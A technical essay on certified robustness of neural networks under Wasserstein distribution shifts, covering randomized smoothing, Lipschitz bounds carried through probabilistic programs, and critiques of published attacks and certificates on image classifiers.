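*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) derives this radius from the Lipschitz constant of Φ⁻¹(h̄), which is 1/σ. But the vote still returns a label, so its output jumps wherever the two leading classes tie.

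The constant 1/(σ√(2π)) therefore applies to a single noisy decision or a reported probability, but not to the outcome of a vote. Because normal noise is symmetric, more than half of the noisy copies of an input in the example raise an alarm exactly when x1 + x2 is above 0.8. A majority vote over an unlimited number of copies therefore undoes the smoothing and reproduces the original alarm, with its worst case of 0.299.

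The vote's radius is still useful because it is a certified lower bound on the distance from an input to the event. We can substitute it for (c − f(x))+/L in the ramp bound to get a W1 certificate for a voting system without needing a Lipschitz constant for the network. In the example, this radius equals the true distance, and the bound is again 0.299.

### What the noise costs

A single noisy decision still takes one evaluation of the network, but a vote or a reported probability takes many. By Hoeffding's inequality, 1,000 evaluations give the alarm probability for one input to within 0.043 with 95% confidence. Making that estimate ten times as accurate takes 100 times as many evaluations. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls the time needed for prediction and certification the method's main weakness.

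Sampling also limits the radius that a vote can certify. If all N noisy copies receive the same label, the exact binomial lower bound on p_A is α^(1/N) at confidence 1 − α. With two classes and α = 0.001, the radius is therefore at most 2.46σ for N = 1,000 and 3.81σ for N = 100,000, even if the network never errs under noise. With more classes, each class needs a confidence bound. *Interpretable but Fragile?* divides α among these bounds so that the whole certificate holds with probability at least 1 − α.

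Adding noise also degrades the input. Keeping the change in every event's probability below 0.1 requires noise with σ ≈ 4ε in each coordinate. On a 784-pixel MNIST image, noise of that size moves the image by about 4ε × √784 = 112ε, over a hundred times further than the shift it protects against. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that too little noise gives a weak certificate and too much destroys the information about the class.

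Ordinary networks tend to do badly on noisy inputs. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) attributes the poor performance of many smoothed classifiers to this. The standard remedy is to train the network on noisy inputs. The certificate limits only the change between P and Q. If the noise lowers accuracy under P to 60%, and the certificate limits the drop from P to Q to 10 points, accuracy under Q is guaranteed only to be at least 50%.

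### Certified accuracy under colour and brightness shifts

*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* applied input noise to Wasserstein shifts in 2022. A later version, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization*, added a second dataset. Their system evaluates an image classifier once, on a randomly altered copy of each image. If the distributions of altered copies for two images at distance t have total variation distance at most ψ(t), and ψ is concave and increasing, then

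|accuracy under Q − accuracy under P| ≤ ψ(ε)

for every Q in the W1 ball. The proof is the coupling argument with ψ(d(X, Y)) in place of L × d(X, Y), followed by Jensen's inequality to move the mean inside ψ. For normal noise, ψ(ε) = erf(ε/(2√2σ)). This is slightly better than the linear bound for small shifts and never vacuous. At ε = 0.8 and σ = 0.2 the linear bound is 1.6, while ψ is 0.95, though a limit of 95 points on the loss of accuracy isn't much use either.

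The distance between images does not have to be Euclidean. Kumar and colleagues define a colour shift by three numbers, one each for the red, green and blue channels. The shift multiplies each channel by two to the power of its number, then rescales the image. Doubling the red channel is a shift of size 1, although it may change thousands of pixel values. They add noise to these three numbers instead of the pixels, which avoids the growth with dimension. The proof requires that two shifts in a row equal a single shift with the sum of their parameters.

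The distance is infinite between images that have different labels or that no such colour transformation connects, so the ball contains only colour shifts. It excludes lens blur and changes in how often each class appears, whatever its radius.

Kumar and colleagues tested a 110-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and a 20-layer network on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and found similar trends. For one colour certificate on CIFAR-10, they used σ = 10, which limits the loss from a mean shift of 1 to erf(1/28.3), or 4 percentage points. For brightness and saturation, they used uniform noise on an interval of length a for each of the two parameters, with ψ(ε) = min(ε/a, 1). With a = 12, the loss from a mean shift of 1 is at most 8.3 percentage points.

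These noise levels are very large. Two channels whose exponents differ by 10 differ in brightness by a factor of 1,000, so with σ = 10 most altered images show only one channel. The certificate holds because the classifier learns to classify images without most of their colour. The hue experiment goes further and rotates every image's hue by a uniformly random angle, so an image and any hue-shifted copy of it produce the same distribution of inputs. This makes ψ = 0, so the certified CIFAR-10 accuracy of 87.9% holds at every radius. Picking one colour channel at random has the same effect for colour shifts and gives 87.1%.

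Kumar and colleagues also compared the certificates with the measured accuracy of networks without randomisation. The certified accuracy was often higher than a normally trained network's measured accuracy under random colour changes, so the bounds aren't vacuous. But a network trained on altered images did at least as well without randomised inputs at test time. Much of the practical robustness comes from training, though the randomisation makes it possible to prove a bound.

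The same bound covers an attacker whose perturbations are limited only on average, and who can therefore leave difficult images alone and attack easy ones. Here the noise is added to the pixels, and ε is the attacker's mean Euclidean perturbation. Certifying a trained model with 100,000 samples and 99.9% confidence took about 25 seconds, because each sample needs only one evaluation. Existing methods take roughly that long to certify a single image.

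Later research has mostly developed smoothing for single inputs instead of whole distributions. For example, *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026) proves that a robustness score for any feature encoder has Lipschitz constant 1/σ after the transformation Φ⁻¹. *Concave Certificates* (2026) covers Wasserstein shifts, but it works with the network's own loss and adds no noise. It examines why activations with the same Lipschitz constant differ in robustness, which a single constant can't express.

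### Noise already in a probabilistic program

A probabilistic program often already contains noise. This noise counts as smoothing if it enters after the shift and before the threshold, and if it has the same distribution in the program and in reality.

In the example's program, suppose only the brightness shifts, by an average of 0.02 from 0.2, and each sensor's own noise stays as modelled. At brightness b, the alarm probability is Φ((2b − 0.8)/0.141), whose steepest slope is 5.64. The alarm probability under Q is then at most 0.0023 + 0.02 × 5.64 = 0.115. If we instead ignore the order of events and allow any shift of size √2 × 0.02 = 0.028 in the readings, the worst-case alarm probability is about 0.20.

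The improvement disappears if the shift can affect the noise. Every worst case of 0.299 in this example already includes sensor noise in P, but that noise doesn't help because Q can rearrange the noisy readings in any way that stays within the ball. If the real noise differs from the modelled noise by at most κ in total variation for every brightness, we can keep the calculation and add κ to the bound. This condition on the noise is stronger than closeness in W1 and needs separate evidence.

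Adding noise after the threshold does not help. Polyanskiy and Wu show that flipping a bit with probability δ multiplies total variation distances by |1 − 2δ|. If a faulty connection flips the alarm signal with probability 0.05, this factor is 0.9. The alarm probability then jumps from 0.05 to 0.95 at the threshold instead of from 0 to 1, so it is still discontinuous. The worst-case alarm probability rises from 0.299 to 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.299 = 0.319.

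The noise must also have a density. If a program adds either 0.1 or −0.1 to the score with equal probability, the alarm probability has two jumps of ½ instead of one jump of 1. The program must also draw new noise for each input. If it draws the noise once and stores it, the alarm still has a fixed threshold, but at a random position.

Noise needs more care when its size depends on the input, as with a camera that is noisier in the dark. Suppose the standard deviation of a single reading jumps from 0.1 to 0.2 at some brightness. The noisy versions of two inputs on either side of the jump have a total variation distance of 0.32, however close the inputs are, so no Lipschitz constant exists there. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) certifies the vote when the noise level is constant within a ball around the input, and the certified radius can't extend beyond that ball. A W1 ball would still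 include distributions that move mass across the jump.

### Smoothing the program's branches

Other research smooths the program without adding noise. An if-statement makes a program's result jump, which biases a popular way of estimating gradients by sampling. *Fast and Correct Gradient-Based Optimisation for Probabilistic Programming via Smoothing* (Khajwal, Ong and Wagner, 2023) gives each program a second, smoothed meaning in which a gradual step replaces the jump. An accuracy coefficient η sets the width of the step, and the smoothed program approaches the original as η shrinks.

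They prove that stochastic gradient descent is correct for the smoothed problem, provided the program passes the checks of a type system. They also prove that choosing η small enough solves the original optimisation problem to any desired tolerance. This second result applies to the unsmoothed program, but it concerns optimisation with the program's own random choices and doesn't cover an unknown Q.

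The alarm shows why the result doesn't carry over to a whole Wasserstein ball. If the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−(f(x) − 0.8)/η)) replaces the threshold, its mean under P approaches the true alarm probability as η shrinks, because P puts no mass exactly on the threshold. But the worst-case Q puts about 30% of its mass exactly on the threshold, where the logistic function is ½ and the original alarm is 1, so under Q the logistic mean and the true alarm probability differ by about 0.15 however small η is. Shrinking η also loosens the Lipschitz bound on the change in the logistic mean, Lε/(4η), which rises from 0.18 at η = 0.1 to 1.77 at η = 0.01.

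*Diagonalisation SGD* (2024) similarly reports that, in optimisation, greater accuracy increases the variance of the gradient estimates. It also notes that the smoothed meaning depends on how the program is written. The tests f(x) ≥ 0.8 and 10f(x) ≥ 8 are equivalent, but with the same η the second has a smoothed step ten times steeper. A certificate for a smoothed program should therefore specify the exact code and the value of η. It applies to the original program only if there is a separate bound on the difference between the two programs under every Q in the ball.

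## Carrying the bound through a program

The bounds so far stop at the network's output or at a decision based on it, but most programs use that result in further steps. A driving simulator might use the hazard score to sample a braking force, update the car's speed and call the network again on the new scene. To bound a quantity at the end of such a program, we have to track how the W1 distance between simulated and real states changes from step to step.

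### Pushing a ball through one step

Let g be a deterministic step with Lipschitz constant L, and write g#P for the pushforward of P through g. Take the coupling (X, Y) of P and Q with the smallest mean distance. Then g(X) follows g#P and g(Y) follows g#Q, so the pair (g(X), g(Y)) is a coupling of the two pushforwards. Its mean distance is at most L × E[d(X, Y)], and hence

W1(g#P, g#Q) ≤ L × W1(P, Q).

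The same argument works for W2 and W∞. Cranko and colleagues used the W1 case to pass from inputs to features in their bound for deep classifiers.

For the hazard score, the radius grows from 0.05 to 0.071. Like the feature ball, the new ball contains distributions that the network can't produce, in this case those with scores above 1, so a bound on the next step may be looser.

### Random steps

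A random step maps each input x to a distribution K(x). The step is L-Lipschitz if W1(K(x), K(x′)) ≤ L × d(x, x′) for every pair of inputs. Such a step also multiplies W1 by at most L. To prove this, we draw (X, Y) from an optimal coupling of P and Q, then draw the two outputs from an optimal coupling of K(X) and K(Y). The outputs have the distributions that the step produces from P and Q, and the mean distance between them is at most L × E[d(X, Y)], which equals L × W1(P, Q).

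Barthe, Espitau and colleagues (2017), in *Proving Expected Sensitivity of Probabilistic Programs*, call this property expected sensitivity. They also allow an additive term, so a distance z becomes at most αz + β. They prove that consecutive steps compose, so after a second step with α′ and β′ the distance is at most α′(αz + β) + β′. Their proof covers discrete distributions. For continuous ones, the best couplings must also depend measurably on the inputs. An explicit coupling, such as giving both runs the same random numbers, usually meets this condition.

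Adding independent noise to the state has L = 1, because two runs that share the noise stay the same distance apart. Averaging over random choices can also make the bound much tighter. Suppose a step multiplies the state by 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. If two runs share these choices, the mean distance between them never grows, so L = 1. A bound that had to hold for every sequence of choices would allow the distance to grow by a factor of 1.5^20 ≈ 3,300 in 20 steps.

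### A normal draw with learned parameters

Suppose a network outputs a mean m and a standard deviation s, and the program draws a number from that normal distribution. For another input, the network outputs m′ and s′. If both runs use the same standard normal number Z, they draw m + sZ and m′ + s′Z. The distance between these is at most |m − m′| + |s − s′| × |Z|, and the mean of |Z| is √(2/π) ≈ 0.80. Therefore

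W1 ≤ |m − m′| + √(2/π) × |s − s′|.

If m and s have Lipschitz constants L_m and L_s as functions of the network's input, the draw has a Lipschitz constant of at most L_m + 0.80 × L_s.

We can often get a tighter bound. The W2 distance between normal distributions with means m and m′ and standard deviations s and s′ is √((m − m′)² + (s − s′)²), and W1 is never larger than W2. So if the network outputs the pair (m, s), any Euclidean Lipschitz constant for it also holds for the draw. For example, let the braking force have mean f(x) and standard deviation 0.1 + 0.2 f(x), where f is the hazard score. The sum gives a constant of 1.64, while the pair gives 1.44. At ε = 0.05, the distribution of the braking force moves by at most 0.072 in W1.

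The mean of the draw can move by at most 0.071, since the standard deviation doesn't affect it. But the standard deviation can affect the mean of whatever the program later computes from the draw.

Many programs keep s positive by having the network output log s. The exponential that recovers s has no finite Lipschitz constant unless log s has an upper limit. Softplus, log(1 + e^r), also gives a positive s, and its slope is always below 1.

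### Error that accumulates in a loop

Suppose a simulator repeats a step K with constant L, while reality follows a slightly different step K′. Let ε(k) bound the W1 distance between simulated and real states after k steps. Applying K to both state distributions gives a distance of at most Lε(k). Replacing K by K′ on the real states adds at most η, the average W1 distance between K(x) and K′(x) over those states. The triangle inequality then gives

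ε(k+1) ≤ Lε(k) + η.

The error must be averaged over real states because the proof uses the simulator's Lipschitz constant. An engineer who measures the error only on simulated states would instead need a Lipschitz constant for the real system, which is harder to certify.

Repeating the recursion n times gives

ε(n) ≤ L^n × ε(0) + η × (1 + L + … + L^(n−1)).

The table shows this bound for η = 0.01 when the simulation starts from the right distribution, and how much an initial distance of 0.05 would add.

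| L | After 20 steps | After 100 steps | Added at step 20 by ε(0) = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.088 | 0.100 | 0.006 |
| 1.0 | 0.200 | 1.000 | 0.050 |
| 1.1 | 0.573 | 1,378 | 0.336 |

When L is below 1, each step shrinks old errors, and the total error never exceeds η/(1 − L), which is 0.1 here. The bound can therefore be useful even if the simulator is slightly wrong at every step, a case where the formula (1 − δ)^n from the first section gives zero. When L is above 1, the bound grows exponentially with the number of steps. If the hazard network scores the state after 20 steps, its mean score can change by at most 0.12 for L = 0.9 and 0.81 for L = 1.1. The second limit barely constrains a score between 0 and 1.

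### Certifying the unrolled program

Multiplying the steps' Lipschitz constants can give a loose bound, just as multiplying the layers' norms can, because the directions that successive steps stretch most may not line up. Consider a step that replaces x1 by 0.5x1 + x2 and x2 by 0.5x2. Its Lipschitz constant is 1.21, so the product over 20 steps is about 43. But x2 halves at every step and soon adds almost nothing to x1, and the Lipschitz constant of the 20 steps together is only about 0.00004.

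To use this, let C_j be a Lipschitz constant for j simulator steps together, with C_0 = 1. Replacing simulated steps by real ones, one at a time, gives

ε(n) ≤ C_n × ε(0) + η × (C_0 + C_1 + … + C_(n−1)).

With η = 0.01 and ε(0) = 0, this is 0.053 after 20 steps, while the step-by-step recursion gives 2.0 and keeps growing.

Certifying the unrolled program takes more computation, because a loop that calls a five-layer network 20 times becomes a 100-layer network. A different ground metric may give much of the benefit with less computation. If we multiply changes in x2 by 3 before measuring distance, the step's Lipschitz constant falls to 0.69. A new error of 0.01 at each step may then measure 0.03, so the total error stays below 0.03/(1 − 0.69) ≈ 0.098. Euclidean distance is never larger than this weighted distance, so the same bound holds for it.

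Randomness can also make the bound loose. *A Pre-Expectation Calculus for Probabilistic Sensitivity* (Aguirre, Barthe and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with two fair coins, x and y. One run tosses x and then y, while the other tosses y and then x. Both end with two independent fair coins, so the distance between their final distributions is 0. But if the runs are coupled one step at a time, and the distance counts as 1 when either coin differs, the best bound is ½. When the first run tosses y, the second already has its result for y. The first run's toss must be fair whatever has already happened, so the two results match only half the time.

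### Hard branches

Suppose the program brakes when f(x) ≥ 0.8 and otherwise continues. This decision is discontinuous at the threshold, so the step generally has no finite Lipschitz constant, and the recursion can't carry the bound through it.

We can get past the branch if we know how much of P's mass is near the threshold. Let each branch have constant L, and suppose that for any single input the two branches' output distributions are at most D apart in W1. A pair of inputs that takes the same branch contributes at most L × d(X, Y) to the mean distance. A pair that splits contributes at most D more. Hence

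W1 after the branch ≤ Lε + D × (probability that the pair splits).

The ramp bound on the event probability also bounds the probability of a split. If X is above the threshold, the ramp at X equals 1. If only Y is above it, the ramp at X plus the scaled distance moved is at least 1, as in the earlier proof. In the running example, a split therefore has probability at most 0.30. With L = 1 and D = 1, the radius grows from 0.05 to 0.35 in one step. To repeat this at the next threshold, we would need the simulator's score distribution there.

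A hard branch doesn't make the Lipschitz constant infinite if its two sides agree at the threshold. ReLU is such a branch, since both sides give 0 there. A braking rule whose force rises continuously from zero at the threshold has a finite constant for the same reason.

### Soft branches

Now let the program take the braking branch with probability p(x), where p has Lipschitz constant ℓ. Give both runs the same uniform random number U, and let each run brake when U is at most its own p. The runs then take different branches with probability |p(x) − p(x′)|, which is at most ℓ × d(x, x′). With L and D as before, the mean distance between the outputs is at most

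L × d(x, x′) + D × ℓ × d(x, x′),

so the whole step has constant at most L + ℓD.

Adding normal noise with standard deviation 0.2 to the hazard score before the threshold gives ℓ = 2.82. With L = 1 and D = 1, the constant is 3.82, so the radius grows from 0.05 to 0.19. One such step may be acceptable, but 20 would multiply the radius by more than 10^11. If both branches have L = 0.9, the loop's constant stays below 1 only if D is below 0.035, so the two branches must lead to almost the same state.

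The argument extends to a program that draws one of several classes using the probabilities a network outputs. Barthe and colleagues include a rule that couples two such draws so that they agree as often as possible. The draws then differ with probability equal to half the sum of the absolute differences between the class probabilities, and this quantity replaces |p(x) − p(x′)| above.

Conditioning on observations can greatly amplify small distances between distributions, because it discards every run inconsistent with the data and rescales the rest. If only 0.1% of runs remain, changing 0.1% of the original runs can replace the entire result.

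### Calculi for whole programs

Computer scientists have turned these coupling arguments into rules that follow a program's syntax. Barthe and colleagues developed a relational program logic, a set of rules for reasoning about two runs of a program at once. Each statement has a bound αz + β on the mean distance between the runs after it, where z is the distance before it. The logic composes the bounds of two statements in sequence, and composes the bound of a loop's body once per iteration when the number of iterations is fixed. *Probabilistic Couplings for Probabilistic Reasoning* (2017) describes the logic's judgments as statements of Lipschitz continuity, with the Wasserstein distance on the outputs.

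Barthe and colleagues' main example is stochastic gradient descent on two training sets of n examples that differ in one example. At each iteration, both runs use the example at the same random position in their training sets. With probability 1/n this is the differing example, and the parameters may move up to 2αL further apart, where α is now the step size and L the Lipschitz constant of the loss. Otherwise, for a smooth convex loss and small enough steps, the parameters get no further apart. The mean distance between them therefore grows by at most 2αL/n per iteration. With n = 10,000, L = 1 and 10,000 steps of size 0.01, the expected loss on any example differs by at most 0.02 between the two training sets. They checked their main examples in EasyCrypt, a proof assistant.

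Aguirre and colleagues work backwards from the end of the program. Suppose a program repeats two statements 20 times, first x ← 0.9x and then x ← x + noise, and we want to bound the distance |x − x′| between two runs at the end. If both runs share the noise, going back through the second statement leaves this expression unchanged, and going back through the first turns it into 0.9|x − x′|. For the loop, the user supplies an invariant, here 0.9^(20−k) × |x − x′| after k iterations, and checks that a single iteration preserves it. At k = 0, this gives a bound of 0.9^20 ≈ 0.12 times the initial distance. They also prove that the core rules of Barthe and colleagues' logic follow from their own.

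Neither system fully covers the programs considered here. Both handle only discrete distributions, so the bound for a normal draw needs the separate proof above. Neither language has a statement for conditioning. Their basic rules for an if-statement require both runs to take the same branch, and Aguirre and colleagues' rule gives an infinite bound when they don't. Both systems have additional rules for some programs whose runs take different branches. An engineer can also run both branches and select a result by computing b × y1 + (1 − b) × y2, where b is a random bit. The program then has no if-statement, and the argument for soft branches applies.

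The rules also take each network's constant as given. It still has to come from one of the certification methods described earlier.

### Wasserstein error in neural dynamics

A control system may use a network to model how the state changes from one step to the next. Figueiredo, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Uncertainty Propagation with Guarantees in Wasserstein Distance*, track the state's distribution by replacing it with a finite set of points c_k, each weighted by the probability π_k of the region around it. Computing the pushforward of these points only requires evaluating the network f at each one. The replacement moves the mass a mean distance θ, so the radius grows from ε to ε + θ before the step.

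The step itself need not use a single Lipschitz constant. Suppose that for each point c_k there are numbers a_k and b_k with

‖f(x) − f(c_k)‖ ≤ a_k × d(x, c_k) + b_k for every x.

Then, in the W1 case, the radius after the step is at most

(largest a_k) × (ε + θ) + Σ π_k b_k.

If f is steep around a point with low probability, we can give that point a smaller a_k and a positive b_k. This lowers the largest a_k, which applies to every point, and adds little to the bound because π_k is small.

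For the earlier two-point distribution, with 90% of the mass at (−0.5, −0.5) and 10% at (0.2, 0.2), the plain Lipschitz bound on the change in the hazard score is 0.071 at ε = 0.05. The first point needs only a = 0.707. Using this a with b = 0.3 for the second point gives a bound of 0.707 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.065. This equals the exact worst case for the mean score, which is reached by moving the second point up to a score of 1 and using the rest of the transport budget to move the first.

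Figueiredo and colleagues' algorithm would miss this pair and return 0.071, because it only tries a_k = 0 or b_k = 0 to keep the search manageable. On their nonlinear benchmarks, they report bounds generally much tighter than the Lipschitz bounds, sometimes by orders of magnitude. For a linear f, the two bounds are equal.

Adams, Figueiredo and Laurenti (2025), in *Formal Uncertainty Propagation for Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Additive Noise*, apply the method to systems that add fresh noise at every step, where the noise distribution is known only to within a Wasserstein radius. With a single constant L, the bound follows the recursion above, with η equal to the noise radius plus L times the Wasserstein error from moving mass to the points. The radius again converges when L is below 1.

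One test used a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, trained to imitate a pendulum. The table gives the certified W2 radius after 20 steps. At each step, the method uses 100 points, which it then merges into a few clusters.

| Initial radius | Noise radius | Radius after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.423 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.610 |
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 2.488 |
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.531 |

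Each unit of noise radius adds about 21 units to the resulting radius, and each unit of initial radius adds about 1.1. Both figures fit the recursion with L ≈ 1.004, so the noise error accumulates almost linearly here, although Adams and colleagues describe the growth as exponential. In the top row, the noise and initial radii account for only about 0.02 of the 0.423 radius. The rest comes from the method's approximations. With 1,000 points and more clusters, the radius falls to 0.355.

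Another of their tests contains a hard branch. Each step multiplies the state's distance from the origin by 0.8 and rotates the state by 22.5 degrees, in a direction that depends on which side of a line it is on. This system has no finite Lipschitz constant, because two states on opposite sides of the line, both 0.5 from the origin, end up 0.31 apart after one step, however close they started. Adams and colleagues treat the system as contracting and say that its radius converges as their theorem predicts, but the theorem requires a Lipschitz constant below 1. The reported radii may still be correct after 20 steps, since every state moves towards the origin, but the theorem doesn't prove that they are.

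Adams and colleagues also use the radii to check a route around obstacles. Their circles are guaranteed to contain the mean state at each step, and they conclude that the mean never enters an obstacle before reaching the target. However, many individual trajectories can collide even if the mean does not. We can bound the collision probability at a given step by applying the ramp to the distance from the obstacle, which has Lipschitz constant 1. With a radius of 0.1 and a ramp 0.5 wide, the shift alone adds 0.2 to the bound. Summing these bounds over 20 steps gives at least 4, which is vacuous for a probability.

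## Testing a certificate and comparing it with alternatives

A certificate is an upper bound on the worst case over a ball, but it doesn't show how far above the worst case it lies. We can bound this gap by constructing a bad distribution inside the ball. Any distribution in the ball gives a lower bound on the worst case, so the worst case lies between that lower bound and the certificate.

For the mean hazard score, the norm product gave a certificate of 0.541 at ε = 0.05. Moving every input by 0.05 in the direction (1, 1) gives a mean score of 0.471. The certificate is therefore at most 0.07 too high, and the increase it allows is at most twice the true worst-case increase. Moving the inputs in the direction (1, 0) instead gives a mean score of 0.450, which would show only that the certificate is at most 0.091 too high.

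When there is no closed formula, we can apply the moving rule to fresh samples from P and record the average distance moved and the average output. Both averages have sampling error, so the rule should use slightly less than the full radius. If the average output exceeds the certificate by more than the sampling error, the certificate is false.

A large gap between a certificate and a test result can mean either that the certificate is loose or that the test distribution was badly chosen. For the probability of a score of at least 0.8, the ramp bound of 0.299 is exact. Moving every input by 0.05 raises this probability only to 0.0099, about a thirtieth of the bound, whereas the worst case moves about 30% of the inputs and leaves the rest in place. Most tests of image classifiers have the same weakness, because they limit the change to each image and so explore only the W∞ ball.

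### Moving the sensitive inputs further

Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, designed an attack (a procedure that searches for damaging changes to the inputs) for larger balls. For a W2 ball of small radius δ, it moves each input in the direction that raises the loss fastest, by a distance of

δ × (gradient length at that input) / (root-mean-square gradient length).

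The mean squared distance moved then equals δ². For W∞, the corresponding formula moves every input by δ, which gives the fast gradient sign method, a standard attack. Repeating this in small steps gives projected gradient descent, another standard attack.

We can use the W2 attack to test an earlier certificate. For P with 90% of its mass at (−0.5, −0.5) and 10% at (0.2, 0.2), the W2 certificate bounded the rise in the mean score by 0.040. The gradient length is 0 at the first point and √2 at the second, so the root-mean-square length is 0.447. The attack leaves the first point in place and moves the second by 0.158, which raises the mean score by 0.022. The dual for squared distance gives the same number, so the attack achieves the largest possible rise, and the certificate overstates it by a factor of 1.8.

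To attack a classifier's accuracy, Bai and colleagues use a loss that is zero for misclassified images and, for the others, depends on the margin between the correct class and the runner-up. If the loss could still rise after an image was misclassified, the attack could use part of the transport budget on further changes to that image, which can't lower the accuracy.

The experiments tested networks from RobustBench, a public collection of networks trained to resist attacks, on CIFAR-10. They compared the W2 attack with AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks that limits the change to each image. Average accuracy was 57.7% under AutoAttack with a limit of 8/255 on the change to any pixel value, and 45.5% under the W2 attack with the same nominal radius.

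With a more common loss that does not ignore misclassified images, the W2 attack left accuracy at 79.0%. The W2 ball contains the W∞ ball, so the worst-case accuracy over the W2 ball is at most 57.7%. The attack was therefore weak, and the 79.0% is no evidence of robustness.

Bai and colleagues also give a lower bound on accuracy under attack that is fast to compute. They call it certified, but it has an error term of unknown size, and they show only that this term shrinks faster than δ as δ goes to zero. At 8/255, the computed bound was wrong for some networks because it exceeded their accuracy under AutoAttack.

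One of its assumptions is also too strong. It requires the distribution of correctly classified inputs to move by much less than δ under every shift in the ball, but a translation by δ that changes no classifications violates this.

### Spending the budget on the easiest images

Le and colleagues' Wasserstein Distributional Attack (WDA) uses more of the W1 ball by splitting each image's mass. It moves a share 1/κ by up to κε and leaves the rest in place, so the mean distance moved is at most ε. With κ = 2, half of each image's mass can move up to twice as far as an ordinary attack allows.

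This split limits the damage because at least half of the clean accuracy survives. A stronger version, WDA++, chooses a separate share for each image. It follows the gradient until the predicted class changes, then uses binary search along the last step to find roughly where the change occurs. This estimates how far each image must move to be misclassified. WDA++ moves the images with the shortest distances first until the budget runs out, as in the exact worst case for an event.

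The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of one network from each of four tests. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, and ImageNet is a much larger set of photographs.

| Test and radius | No attack | AutoAttack (W∞) | WDA++ (W2) | WDA++ (W1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, largest pixel change, 8/255 | 93.7 | 73.7 | 46.5 | 32.9 |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance, 0.5 | 95.5 | 85.0 | 66.7 | 55.6 |
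| CIFAR-100, largest pixel change, 8/255 | 73.9 | 39.2 | 10.9 | 6.7 |
| ImageNet, largest pixel change, 4/255 | 78.6 | 59.7 | 31.0 | 18.0 |

In the first row, AutoAttack causes the network to misclassify 20% of the images by changing each by at most 8/255. WDA++ causes it to misclassify 61%. WDA++ doesn't change the 6% that are already misclassified or the third that it abandons, so it can change the rest by about 13/255 on average while keeping the mean over all images at 8/255.

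The simpler WDA with κ = 2 lowers the same network's accuracy to 65.3%. Since half the mass is not moved and keeps its clean accuracy of 93.7%, accuracy on the moved half must be 36.8%. An ordinary attack limited to 16/255 per image would therefore lower accuracy about as much as WDA++ does with a mean of 8/255.

Le and colleagues conclude that standard benchmarks significantly overestimate robustness, but this is true only if the shift can concentrate its changes on the most vulnerable images. For a camera whose error never exceeds 8/255 at any pixel, AutoAttack tests the right set of perturbations, and the 32.9% figure doesn't apply.

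The 32.9% is only an upper bound on the worst-case accuracy, because gradient search may overestimate how far an image must move to be misclassified. But the published algorithm never restricts pixels to their valid range. If the code doesn't either, some of the altered images could not come from a real camera, and the worst-case accuracy over a ball restricted to valid images might be higher.

These results also don't show how loose Le and colleagues' own certificates are. Their theorems bound the mean loss, while the table reports accuracy, and the paper gives no certified values for these networks.

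### Upper and lower bounds for ReLU networks

Le and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the mean loss of ReLU classifiers. With Euclidean distance, the slope L in the upper bound is √2 times the largest operator norm of the network's matrix across the regions where the network is linear. They use this slope for the cross-entropy loss and a loss based on the margin between class scores.

For the lower bound, they consider only directions in which an input can travel forever without leaving its region. These directions form the region's recession cone. Let S be the fastest rate at which a wrong class's score can gain on the correct one in such a direction. For every ε,

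E_P[loss] + Sε ≤ worst mean loss over the W1 ball ≤ E_P[loss] + Lε.

The proof of the lower bound resembles Kuhn and colleagues' proof for convex losses. It works by taking a fraction ε/t of the total mass from a single image with the appropriate label and moving it a distance t in the direction that raises the loss fastest. The network stays linear along the whole path, so for large t the mean loss rises by about Sε.

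The upper and lower bounds are equal if two conditions hold in the region with the largest norm. The steepest input direction must lie in that region's recession cone, and the output change that the region amplifies most must be the difference between two class scores. Le and colleagues give an example with two inputs, two classes and eight hidden neurons in which the bounds are equal. Checking every region of a large network is impractical, so they also give a weaker lower bound that uses only the regions containing data.

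As in the convex case, the argument needs unbounded inputs, so the lower bound can fail when pixel values have limits. Even without such limits, S may be too small to be useful. The hazard score changes only in the strip where x1 + x2 lies between 0 and 1. The only directions that stay in this strip forever are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the score is constant along both. If we use the hazard score as the first class's score in a two-class network and fix the other class's score at 0, then S = 0 and the lower bound gives no increase, even though shifting the inputs can change the mean loss.

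### The lower bound for smooth networks is false

For differentiable networks, Le and colleagues state a similar theorem without the recession cone. Here S is the fastest rate at which a wrong class can gain on the correct one at any input, and the theorem again gives a lower bound of E_P[loss] + Sε for every ε. This bound grows without limit as ε increases, so it can't hold for a network with bounded outputs.

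We can check this with a network that has one hidden neuron. Let the two class scores be tanh(x) and −tanh(x), and let P put all its mass at x = 0 with the first class as the correct label. The cross-entropy loss there is log 2 ≈ 0.69. The difference between the scores changes at a rate of up to 2, so the theorem gives a lower bound of 0.69 + 2ε. But the loss never exceeds log(1 + e²) ≈ 2.13, so the bound is false for every ε above 0.72.

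It is also false for smaller radii. The steepest slope of the loss itself is less than 1.18, so the worst-case mean loss is at most 0.69 + 1.18ε.

The proof adds no condition that would exclude this network. It refers back to the ReLU argument, which requires a constant slope along an infinitely long path. The recession cone guarantees this for ReLU networks, but a smooth network's slope at one point doesn't determine its slope far away. The paper's kinked-loss example does not reach the Lipschitz bound for a similar reason.

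A correct lower bound could use the average slope of the loss over very long moves. The paper's conclusion describes the result in terms of asymptotic behaviour, but the theorem doesn't include that condition. The error affects only the lower bound, and the upper bound still holds for any valid Lipschitz constant of the loss.

### Hellinger balls

Some alternatives to Wasserstein certificates don't need a Lipschitz constant. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, use the Hellinger distance, which compares how much probability density two distributions assign to each input. For densities p and q,

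H(P, Q) = √(1 − ∫√(pq)).

It is 0 when the distributions are equal and 1 when they have no inputs in common, however close those inputs may be.

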